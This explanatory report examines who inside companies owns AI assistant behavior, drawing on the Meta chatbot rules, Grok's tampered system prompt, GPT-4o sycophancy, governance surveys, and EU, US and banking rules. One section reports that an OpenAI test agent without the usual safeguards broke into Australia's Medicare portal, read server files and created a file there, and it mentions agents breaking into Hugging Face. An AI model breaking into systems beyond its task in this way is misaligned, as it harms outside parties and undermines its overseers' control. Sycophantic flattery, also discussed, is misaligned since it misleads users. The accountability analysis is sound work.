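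The document's purpose may have made this easier. It stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a reviewer could approve an answer as tolerable without asking whether Meta wanted its chatbot to give it. The document therefore defined the intended behavior only partly, setting an outer limit without specifying what a good answer to a lonely 12-year-old would be. Responsibility for failures was also missing. No approver seems to have been responsible for rereading the rules after approval, and the Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* criticizes the company for leaving them unrevised until Reuters exposed them.

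Court documents from January 2026 describe a clearer conflict at Meta. New Mexico had sued the company over sexual material reaching children and filed internal messages as evidence. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors*, the messages indicate that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but the generative AI group's leaders refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

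Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages himself. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports that the evidence includes a colleague's summary from February 2024, according to which he wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams proposed but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had warned that sexualized conversations could become a main use of the chatbots among teenagers. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents.

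If the messages are accurate, safety staff took responsibility for the problem, a senior policy executive agreed that it was serious, and Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided against them. The decision clearly had an owner. The safety staff lacked the power to block him, and a better list of responsibilities probably wouldn't have given it to them. The messages concern access and parental controls, and they don't show that Zuckerberg knew about the passages in the content standards. Those passages could still have been an oversight.

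### Grok's system prompt

A single employee can change an assistant's behavior if they don't have to involve anyone else. In the early hours of May 14, 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's assistant, and Grok then brought up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI restored the old prompt and blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and values.

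xAI did have a process for reviewing changes to the prompt. According to its statement, published by IT-Online, someone had got around it. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Besides starting to publish its prompts, it said it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* recalls that the company blamed a February episode on a change by an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Too many people could change Grok's behavior, and no one could effectively stop a change before it reached users. Blaming an unauthorized change is also convenient for xAI, because it places the fault with one person and leaves the company's intentions out of it. xAI did not publicly name the employee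 responsible for the May change, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and this time xAI blamed faulty instructions. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), members of the US Congress asked the company which checks it had actually introduced after May and whether it had followed its usual process before the later update. The answers would help locate the failure. If the July instructions had skipped the review, the new checks had failed within two months. If reviewers had approved them, xAI had people who could stop a bad prompt but apparently no test that would have shown them what this one would do.

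The letter also asked about intended behavior, specifically whether xAI planned any version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". A reviewer can't reject an instruction for making an assistant too provocative unless somebody has decided how provocative it should be.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI promised in 2025 to block launches over bad behavior, but a launch rule doesn't cover what a model does before launch. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system.

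Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. All times are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, around 4–5 a.m. (June 18 in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
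| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | The security team emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach |

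OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, but the agent had read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file there.

Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for almost two months. The security team found it only in a review of billions of past test and training runs, which the company began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) described it as the latest of several such incidents that OpenAI had missed for months. The company had kept records of what its agents did, but nobody reliably read them in time.

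During the next delay, of about four weeks, the security team knew about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that Kwon told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. He didn't name the person who had decided to wait. It is also unclear when Altman, the lawyers or the policy staff learned of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian, notes that Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman didn't mention the breach, but that doesn't establish whether Altman knew about it.

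OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Kwon conceded this at the hearing, saying the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI had some reason to check the facts first, since a false alarm wastes an agency's time and the company eventually had to inform more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. Anthropic had found no breach of Australian government sites in its own records, so that assurance is untested there.

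The choice of address added to the delay. OpenAI's security team used the inbox for reporting security flaws, as a security team that finds a flaw in someone's website ordinarily would. A policy team that dealt with governments would probably have treated a company's agent breaking into a national health system as a diplomatic matter and called a minister's office. Each function would have been following its normal practice. The Australian side also had a gap, because the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

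OpenAI lacked a function that answered for failures. It had people who could find the breach and others who could apologize for it, but it seems to have had no rule about who must tell the victim, how soon, and through which channel. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for both the breach and the response. The company has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, monitor new models more closely during training, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

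OpenAI has disclosed less about who made the earlier decision to let an agent without the usual safeguards reach live websites. Preventing this would have required someone at the company with the power to stop a test. The power to block releases would not have been enough, because OpenAI was not releasing anything.

### Whether commercial pressure would have won anyway

A skeptic could argue that none of these arrangements matters much, because a company that needs users and investors will release whatever keeps them. In this view, if a behavior team has a veto, executives will pressure the team, replace its leader or narrow the veto.

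The GPT-4o case gives this view considerable support. The version that OpenAI restored on April 28 was itself too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the restored version, from March, was one of them. Restoring the most readily available version made sense in an emergency, but OpenAI knew about the fault by then and kept that version anyway, because going back further would have meant losing better scores in mathematics, science and coding.

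Other companies have the same incentive. Platformer describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. Those who received flattering answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated the flattering answers more highly, trusted the chatbots more, and said they were more likely to ask them for advice again. If people reward flattery this consistently, any lab that relies on their ratings will face this incentive at every launch.

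Commercial pressure better explains why a team's claim to a task was overruled than why no team claimed it. Anthropic also needed customers and investors, yet it had a test for sycophancy three years before OpenAI added one to its launches. Such a test takes little work and doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. The same is true of counting conversations that show signs of distress, which might have warned OpenAI of harm that later led to lawsuits. Pressure can still contribute indirectly, because a company in a hurry hires people to build features before it hires people to look for faults.

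Among the other incidents, the explanation best fits the messages about Zuckerberg, because Meta was competing for young users and he reportedly rejected restrictions that staff had argued for. It fits Grok's May episode poorly, since xAI gained nothing obvious from an assistant that kept bringing up South Africa. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a reason to delay bad news, but the delay made the news worse, and Kwon's explanation that staff wanted more facts is at least as plausible.

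Giving a behavior team a veto also makes the team harder to overrule. In April 2025 the decision-makers overruled a team that had only a feeling to go on. If a sycophancy test had existed and HH had failed it, they would have had to dismiss a failing score. If a named person had been required to approve the model's behavior, that person would have had to sign for it. Executives might still have launched HH, but there would have been a record of who had accepted the risk.

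None of these incidents includes a launch that somebody stopped over an assistant's everyday behavior despite good user numbers. Such a case would be the best evidence against the skeptic. The closest is the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a popular model with a less flattering one and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals for the rest of the year included raising the number of daily users by 5%.

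## Interviews and surveys on who is responsible inside companies

The incidents involved AI developers that got into trouble. The companies covered by interviews and surveys are more typical, and many of them use AI that someone else built.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. The interviewees worked in areas such as cybersecurity, data analysis, customer support and marketing, at companies where AI was already part of core business processes. Some said that departments did not want to be responsible for complying with AI rules and thought another department should ensure compliance. They said departments particularly disliked keeping the records, which they saw as a distraction from their main goals.

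McCormack and colleagues don't report how many interviewees described this. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten complained that departments worked in isolation. Where people placed responsibility also depended on their jobs. Those in security and data analysis talked about weaknesses in the system itself, while those in marketing or business development tended to see accountability as the job of the supplier or the compliance department.

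Even colleagues who want to help may lack the information to do so. For *AI LEGO* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues interviewed eight people in the United States who develop, manage or design AI products. Developers rarely explained their design choices in a form that colleagues could question, and teams relied on improvised documents. Non-technical staff who did get the information often had no method for working out whom a design might harm.

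Wu and colleagues then built a web tool in which developers lay out a plan stage by stage and their colleagues check each stage against a list of questions and imaginary users generated by a language model. Eighteen practitioners in six teams tested it. On average, they found 195% more harmful design choices with the tool than with Google Docs and an existing worksheet. The test covered only the early design of a product, and teams may not fix the harmful choices they find.

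Earlier studies had mostly interviewed people who already did this kind of work. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (*Owning Ethics*, 2019) talked to "ethics owners" at Silicon Valley companies, who had to fit ethics into their employers' belief in merit, technical solutions and the market. Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners, who described unclear accountability and incentives that worked against them. Ali and colleagues (2023) found that ethics workers struggled because companies put product launches first, ethics was hard to measure, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on.

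McCormack and colleagues' interviews confirm much of this. Thirteen of the 15 interviewees described a rush to introduce AI without proper attention to the risks, and testing for bias was usually informal and depended on someone's personal interest. But more of the work is now compliance, such as keeping records and obtaining certificates. Bonuses often depended on certification, so employees had a financial reason to make sure a system passed.

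Having a clear decision-maker did not always help. A senior data analyst described asking senior leaders to choose between versions of a model that balanced profit and bias differently. The analyst said the leaders chose mainly based on their financial targets.

These interviews can't show how common any of this is. McCormack and colleagues recruited their 15 interviewees through their own professional networks, and none was a machine-learning engineer.

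### Which team leads AI governance

Surveys cover more companies, but most are about AI governance, meaning the policies, reviews and records through which an organization controls its use of AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, and legal and compliance teams in another 22%. IT led in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%.

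The report's case studies suggest how a team comes to lead AI governance. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that more advanced AI might raise legal problems. That department brought in IT and still runs AI governance. In Abbott's terms, it diagnosed the problem as a legal one and gained jurisdiction over it.

*Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, an interview in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, gives a very different figure, citing IAPP research as showing that 67% of companies give privacy teams primary responsibility. This is probably a misreading. In the IAPP's summary, 67% is the share of respondents who felt confident of complying with the European Union's AI Act if their privacy team was in charge. An IAPP infographic prints the number beside a phrase about the privacy function having primary responsibility,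 so a reader could easily miss that it measures confidence.

| Figure for privacy teams | Share of whom | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Respondents overall | The privacy team has primary responsibility for AI governance |
| 57% | Respondents overall | The privacy team has, or will have, additional responsibility for it |
| 67% | Respondents whose privacy team has primary responsibility | They are somewhat or totally confident of complying with the AI Act |

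If all 670 people answered both questions, about 147 had a privacy team in charge, and about 99 of those were confident. The share who said privacy teams were taking on extra work (57%) can be higher than the share with a privacy team in charge (22%) because respondents could name several teams that were taking on extra work. More than half also named legal, security and IT.

All three figures come from the same survey, so the choice of respondents doesn't explain why they differ, but it does make the 22% less reliable. The IAPP sent its next annual survey to its own members, according to *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025). Ashley Casovan, who runs the association's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". Companies without privacy staff are probably underrepresented, so the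 true share of companies where the privacy function leads may be lower than 22%.

The IAPP also found that only 36% of respondents were confident where IT led, compared with 74% where ethics and compliance did. It concluded that privacy or ethics and compliance teams were better candidates to lead. But the survey measured confidence rather than actual compliance, and some respondents were presumably rating their own team. Organizations where IT led were also less likely to use AI, so they may have had less reason to study the law.

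The IAPP does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of this report. Its governance survey that year had nearly 600 respondents, but the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026) uses the survey to rank risks, not to establish who is in charge. In September 2026, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduced definitions that separate the executives accountable for AI governance from the professionals who carry it out. An association that defines the roles in a new field is also laying claim to that field, much as the sustainability managers did with their rating system.

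### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 professionals who was ultimately responsible for AI. Of those polled, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know.

ISACA's preview of the results does not give the exact question. Some respondents may have thought of the person who would fix a fault, and others of the person who would lose their job over it. The 20% also measures what employees know rather than what their companies have decided, and an auditor may never have heard who is responsible. But an arrangement is of little use if the staff on duty don't know about it when an assistant starts giving dangerous advice.

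ISACA also asked respondents how quickly their organizations could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six percent did not know, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that most large companies have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens after an incident. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), which draws on the same survey of more than 500 US business leaders, 74% believed their organization could pass an AI compliance audit, while 27% called their governance program fully mature. Schellman sells audits, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

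### One owner or several

Company directors and executives seem to disagree about how much a clear owner matters. Jayne and Thies (2026), in *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not*, surveyed 108 people in February and March 2026 for Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises companies on executive pay and leadership. Respondents could choose three of ten factors that most affected an organization's preparedness for AI. 45% of directors and 22% of top executives chose "Clear executive ownership and decision rights", while 18% of directors and 49% of executives chose the quality and security of their data.

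Only 11 directors answered, so the 45% represents five people. If one of the five had chosen differently, the figure would have been 36%. The 22% represents about nine of 41 executives. An executive who left ownership out of their top three may still consider it important.

In the same survey, Pearl Meyer asked executives which level currently needed the most attention and capability to manage AI well. Some 32% named the top executives as a group, 22% the level just below, 27% the leaders of business units, and 17% the heads of functions such as legal or finance. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026), published in Fortune, reported these answers as a split over who owned AI. But an executive could choose business leaders because they need the most help, without thinking that they are in charge.

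Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey report, told Gerut that executives aren't much troubled by who owns AI, because so many of them have some part in their company's AI. Directors see the company from outside, and shared responsibility can look to them as if nobody is in charge.

The executives have a reasonable case, because no single manager is likely to understand the law, the data, the software and the customers well enough to decide everything alone. Mastercard's arrangement, which the IAPP describes, shows how sharing can work. A core team screens the company's AI projects and calls in specialists, such as an intellectual property lawyer, when it sees a particular risk. Anything potentially high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. Many people contribute, but everyone can find out where a difficult case goes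 next. However, Mastercard provided the case study, and it doesn't include a dispute that tested the arrangement.

A second Pearl Meyer survey partly supports the directors. Thies and Jayne (2026), in *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test*, asked 116 people in May and June whether their organization consistently had clear executive ownership of AI decisions. Among top executives, 34% said it did, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of people below the top level. Executives may therefore find it unclear who decides, even if they rank ownership below data quality.

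Sharing also requires executives to accept a loss in their own area when the company needs it. If marketing wants an assistant to sound more agreeable and the claims department wants it to make fewer wrong promises, one of them has to give way. In the second survey, 80% of chief executives thought their senior team could make such trade-offs, but only 30% of the other top executives agreed. Respondents whose teams consistently made these trade-offs were also more likely to report clear ownership of AI decisions (58% versus 26%). However, the same person answered both questions, and someone who is happy at work may answer both favorably.

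Directors may want clear ownership without wanting one person in charge. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 625 chief executives and directors for *Split Decisions* (2026), a much larger sample than Pearl Meyer's. Most of each group thought the executive leadership team should lead AI strategy, and fewer than 10% of each wanted a chief AI officer to lead it. In practice, 47% of the chief executives said they were leading AI implementation themselves.

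The two sides may therefore be closer than the first survey suggests. Executives can share the work while a named person settles disagreements, which would meet much of the directors' concern. But that person would have to do more than General Motors' "Executive Champion" did.

### Governing AI and owning an assistant's behavior

None of these surveys covered who decides what an assistant should say to a customer. Casovan described AI governance to AdExchanger as writing policies, setting up committees, following standards, evaluating systems for bias and security risks, and arranging audits. A company could do all of this well and still have an assistant that gives bad advice.

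Suppose a travel insurer buys access to a lab's model and puts an assistant on its website. A customer whose mother has fallen ill asks whether the insurer will refund a trip if he cancels. The assistant expresses sympathy and says yes. But the policy excludes illnesses the customer knew about when he booked, and his mother had been in treatment for months.

The insurer's privacy team leads AI governance. Before launch, it checked that the assistant wouldn't reveal medical details and recorded its approval. IT keeps the assistant running. The claims department knows the exclusion well but has never seen the assistant's conversations. A manager answering the IAPP's survey could truthfully say that the privacy team has primary responsibility for AI governance, even though nobody is responsible for whether the assistant describes the insurance policy correctly.

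The surveys could also miss someone who does own the assistant's behavior. A small insurer might have no AI governance team, but its head of customer service might read the assistant's conversations every morning and correct its instructions the same day. In a survey, this company would look less organized than the first one, although its customers would probably get better answers.

### What a deployer can change

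If the first insurer puts its head of claims in charge of the assistant, she will still control only some of what shapes its answers.

| What shapes the answer | The insurer's control |
|---|---|
| System prompt, connected documents and tools | Direct, within the lab's rules |
| Filters, and transfers to human staff | Direct |
| Which model and version to use | A choice among those on offer, until the lab retires a version |
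| Post-training | Limited; some labs let customers train a model further on their own examples |
| Pre-training, the lab's reward signals and its fixed boundaries | None |

She can connect the policy documents, tell the assistant to quote the relevant exclusion, and send any question about a particular claim to her staff. She can also test the assistant on a few hundred old claims, since she knows how each was decided. These measures would probably prevent most wrong promises about illness.

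She can't remove whatever tendency the model has to tell hopeful people what they want to hear. It might return when a customer asks about a missed flight, if nobody tested that. A new version of the model may behave differently under the same instructions, so she would have to repeat the tests whenever the insurer switched versions. Her staff could retrain an open-weight model, which a company can download and run itself, and keep the same version indefinitely. They would need the skill to do so, and they still might not know what data the model was first trained on.

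TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, has a good deal of control over the outside models it uses, although it doesn't train them. According to the IAPP, it runs them on its own platform, protects the data that goes into them, and has agreements with their makers. Any employee can join a "purple team" that tries to break new tools and suggests fixes, and TELUS does not release a tool until it considers it safe. The company can therefore block a release and has some power to change an assistant's behavior, but it depends on the supplier to fix faults that come from the model's original training.

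Ten of McCormack and colleagues' 15 interviewees described having to trust other companies' compliance blindly, and some felt that even visiting a supplier would not confirm it. One interviewee said that openness between supplier and client allowed the client to ask for changes to the model or for more points at which a person checks its work. A supplier is more likely to grant such a request to a large bank than to a small insurer.

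A deployer may not have chosen to deploy an assistant. Casovan pointed out that an update to existing software can add an AI chatbot, so a company first has to find out where it is using AI. Turning such a feature off is often the strongest control available, but someone has to notice the feature and have permission to turn it off.

The customer with the canceled trip will complain to the insurer, no matter which company's decisions produced the answer. The insurer may also have its own legal duties. It can refund him and correct the system prompt the same afternoon. But the head of claims has to ask the lab to make the model itself less agreeable, and the lab's other customers may be asking for a friendlier one.

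## Rules and proposals for naming an owner

In a case much like the insurer's, Jake Moffatt, a Canadian traveler, took Air Canada to a tribunal and won. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's real policy, on a page the answer linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

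British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the company responsible for all the information on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

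Rivers did not decide which department should have taken that care, because he did not have to. It could have been the staff who set fares, the web team or a supplier. The ruling holds the company responsible to the customer but lets it choose who inside sets, changes and checks the chatbot's answers. The ruling also depended on a false statement about a refund, whereas an assistant that flatters someone into a bad decision may never say anything false.

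### What existing rules require

Some rules deal with responsibilities inside a company. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and California has SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and companies can be certified against it. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework.

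| Rule | Who follows it | Requirement on responsibility | Does it cover flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it | Divide four responsibilities among levels of the company | Only if it creates a risk on a very large scale |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to competent people with authority | Only within a high-risk use, such as hiring |
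| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish how the company governs catastrophic risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that choose to | Define and allocate roles for AI | If the organization includes it |
| NIST framework | Organizations that choose to | Document roles; executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | If the organization includes it |

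The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is the most specific about who should do what. Under the code, a developer divides responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, into four parts.

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or an independent council.
- Ownership goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and give parts of the job to managers below them.
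- Support and monitoring go to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product.
- Assurance goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

A developer that does all this is presumed to have met the commitment, though other ways of meeting it are allowed. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An owner needs computing power to retrain a model.

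The code makes research leaders own the risks they create, as Mark Chen wanted in the dispute over OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization, and puts monitoring outside research, as his critics wanted. An executive with Mia Glaese's title, vice president of research and safety, would not seem to fit the monitoring role. OpenAI has signed the code and may have named somebody else.

The code is voluntary, and its chairs say in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that this chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

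The code does not name flattery as a risk. Every developer that signs must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which hardly fits an assistant that praises one person's business plan. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to public mental health, and a company could include flattery among these. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and flattery may not qualify because much weaker models also flatter people.

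The code applies more easily to the consequences of flattery than to flattery itself. If a model's involvement leads to a death, the developer must report it within 10 days of learning of the involvement. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. A company might therefore have to explain to a regulator how its assistant harmed a user, even though the code never required it to have an owner for the behavior that caused the harm.

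SB 53 is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Bad advice given to a million people separately doesn't count. The law protects employees who report such dangers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab's job descriptions may therefore affect which employees the law protects.

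Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to choose people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee a high-risk system. An employer that uses an assistant to rank job applicants would need such a person. But if an employee asks the same assistant whether to resign, that is not a high-risk use. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

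ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework could cover any behavior, because each organization decides which risks to include. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists overreliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it as risks. Neither the standard nor the framework specifies which function should own such a problem. The travel insurer described earlier could probably meet both without anyone checking what its assistant told customers about cancellations.

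### The three lines model

The EU code's four responsibilities resemble an older scheme from corporate risk management called the three lines model, or three lines of defense. The first line is the people who make and sell a product, who also manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk or compliance, who help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

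In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a design for labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. In the first line, the senior researcher in charge of each project manages its risks, and responsibility rises through their managers to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advised against dividing that responsibility between two executives, because that can dilute it. Risk managers and lawyers would make up most of the second line. The third line is internal audit. The labs usually had no internal audit team at the time, so they would have to create one or give the task to at least one person.

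He concluded that companies should generally avoid using technical safety, ethics and policy staff as the second line, even though they might seem the obvious choice, because they rarely thought of themselves as responsible for managing risk. A behavior team is hard to place in this scheme. If it trains the model, it is making the product and belongs in the first line, but if it only writes the specification and comments on test results, it may not belong to any line.

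According to Schuett, a risk can go unmanaged because nobody is responsible for it, because two teams each believe the other is, or because the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to deal with it. Drawing up the three lines should expose some of these gaps, especially if auditors look for them. For example, an auditor who compared OpenAI's specification with its list of launch tests in April 2025 could have found that a sycophancy test was missing.

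Critics of the model point out that companies tend to reward the first line for profit, and that the second line may lack the skill or independence to challenge it. The second line may also not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Others complain that having "several people in charge" leaves nobody really in charge.

Companies have still adopted the model widely. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had implemented it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Researchers can't easily assign companies to different structures at random, and each company implements the model in its own way. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany compared business units that auditors had examined with units they hadn't. Managers of the audited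 units perceived a greater decline in risk, but the audits might have reassured them without reducing the risk.

### Model owners and validators in banks

Banks have long used statistical models for tasks such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong. In the usual arrangement, outlined in Osterrieder's course notes on the guidance, the business unit that builds a model also owns it, and separate validators test it.

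A separate validator can still yield to pressure from the people who want a model approved. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring the risk of a London trading portfolio, and the model roughly halved the reported risk. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The traders' unit had pressed the bank's model review group for quick approval, and the task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result. The unit also never finished the improvements it had promised in return for approval.

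In April 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks identify the individuals responsible for each main activity, from developing a model to monitoring it in use. It also describes "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to be objective about it, and enough standing to get it fixed. JPMorgan's reviewers seem to have had too little standing. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on its rigor, not on the validators' position in the organization.

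This guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they considered too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's model for predicting defaults but not the assistant that talks to its customers.

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after a presidential order. Under the framework, a bank's board and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is not binding on banks. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own new set of questions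 for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

To decide which uses deserve the most control, the OCC (2026) suggests ranking them by what could happen if they fail, not by how sophisticated the technology is. This is the framework's most useful idea for an AI lab. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A lab could rank behaviors in the same way. The same tendency may lead a model to congratulate someone on a new haircut and on a decision to stop taking a medicine, but only the second behavior needs an owner who can stop a release.

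### Three designs and a resignation letter

Suppose a warehouse supervisor comes home from a bad shift and tells a lab's AI assistant that he wants to quit and make furniture for a living. The assistant calls the plan courageous and drafts a resignation letter, which he sends that night. It does this without asking whether he has savings or customers, or whether he could try the business on weekends first.

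One way to find out who should have prevented a failure is to make a table of each task and the person responsible for it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method for outside reviews of AI systems around such a table, which they call a responsibility assignment matrix. They tried the method on a company's tool for labeling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each.

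The table below shows who would hold each of the four parts of ownership in the supervisor's case under three designs. A lab could put one person in charge of all behavior, appoint different owners for different subjects, or appoint one owner and have someone independent check their work.

| | One owner | Owners by subject | Owner with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the intended behavior | Head of assistant behavior | Leads for money, mental health and tone, each for their own subject | Head of assistant behavior |
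| Changes it | Training staff, on the head's orders | Training staff, at a lead's request | Training staff, on the head's orders |
| Can block a release over it | Head of assistant behavior | A lead whose subject it falls under | The head, or a reviewer outside research and product |
| Answers for the failure | Head of assistant behavior | Whichever lead accepts the complaint | The head for the advice, the reviewer for a missed warning |
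| Gap that remains | Nobody tests the head's judgment | Quitting a job is nobody's subject | The reviewer may test only what the specification mentions |

With one owner, people know where to send a complaint about the letter, and the person who receives it can have the model changed. The safety lead in the experiments with AI agents had similar power and could edit any file. But if the head of behavior likes a warm assistant, or earns a bonus when people use it more, nobody else is in a position to object. GM's engineer had the same freedom when he approved his own substandard switch.

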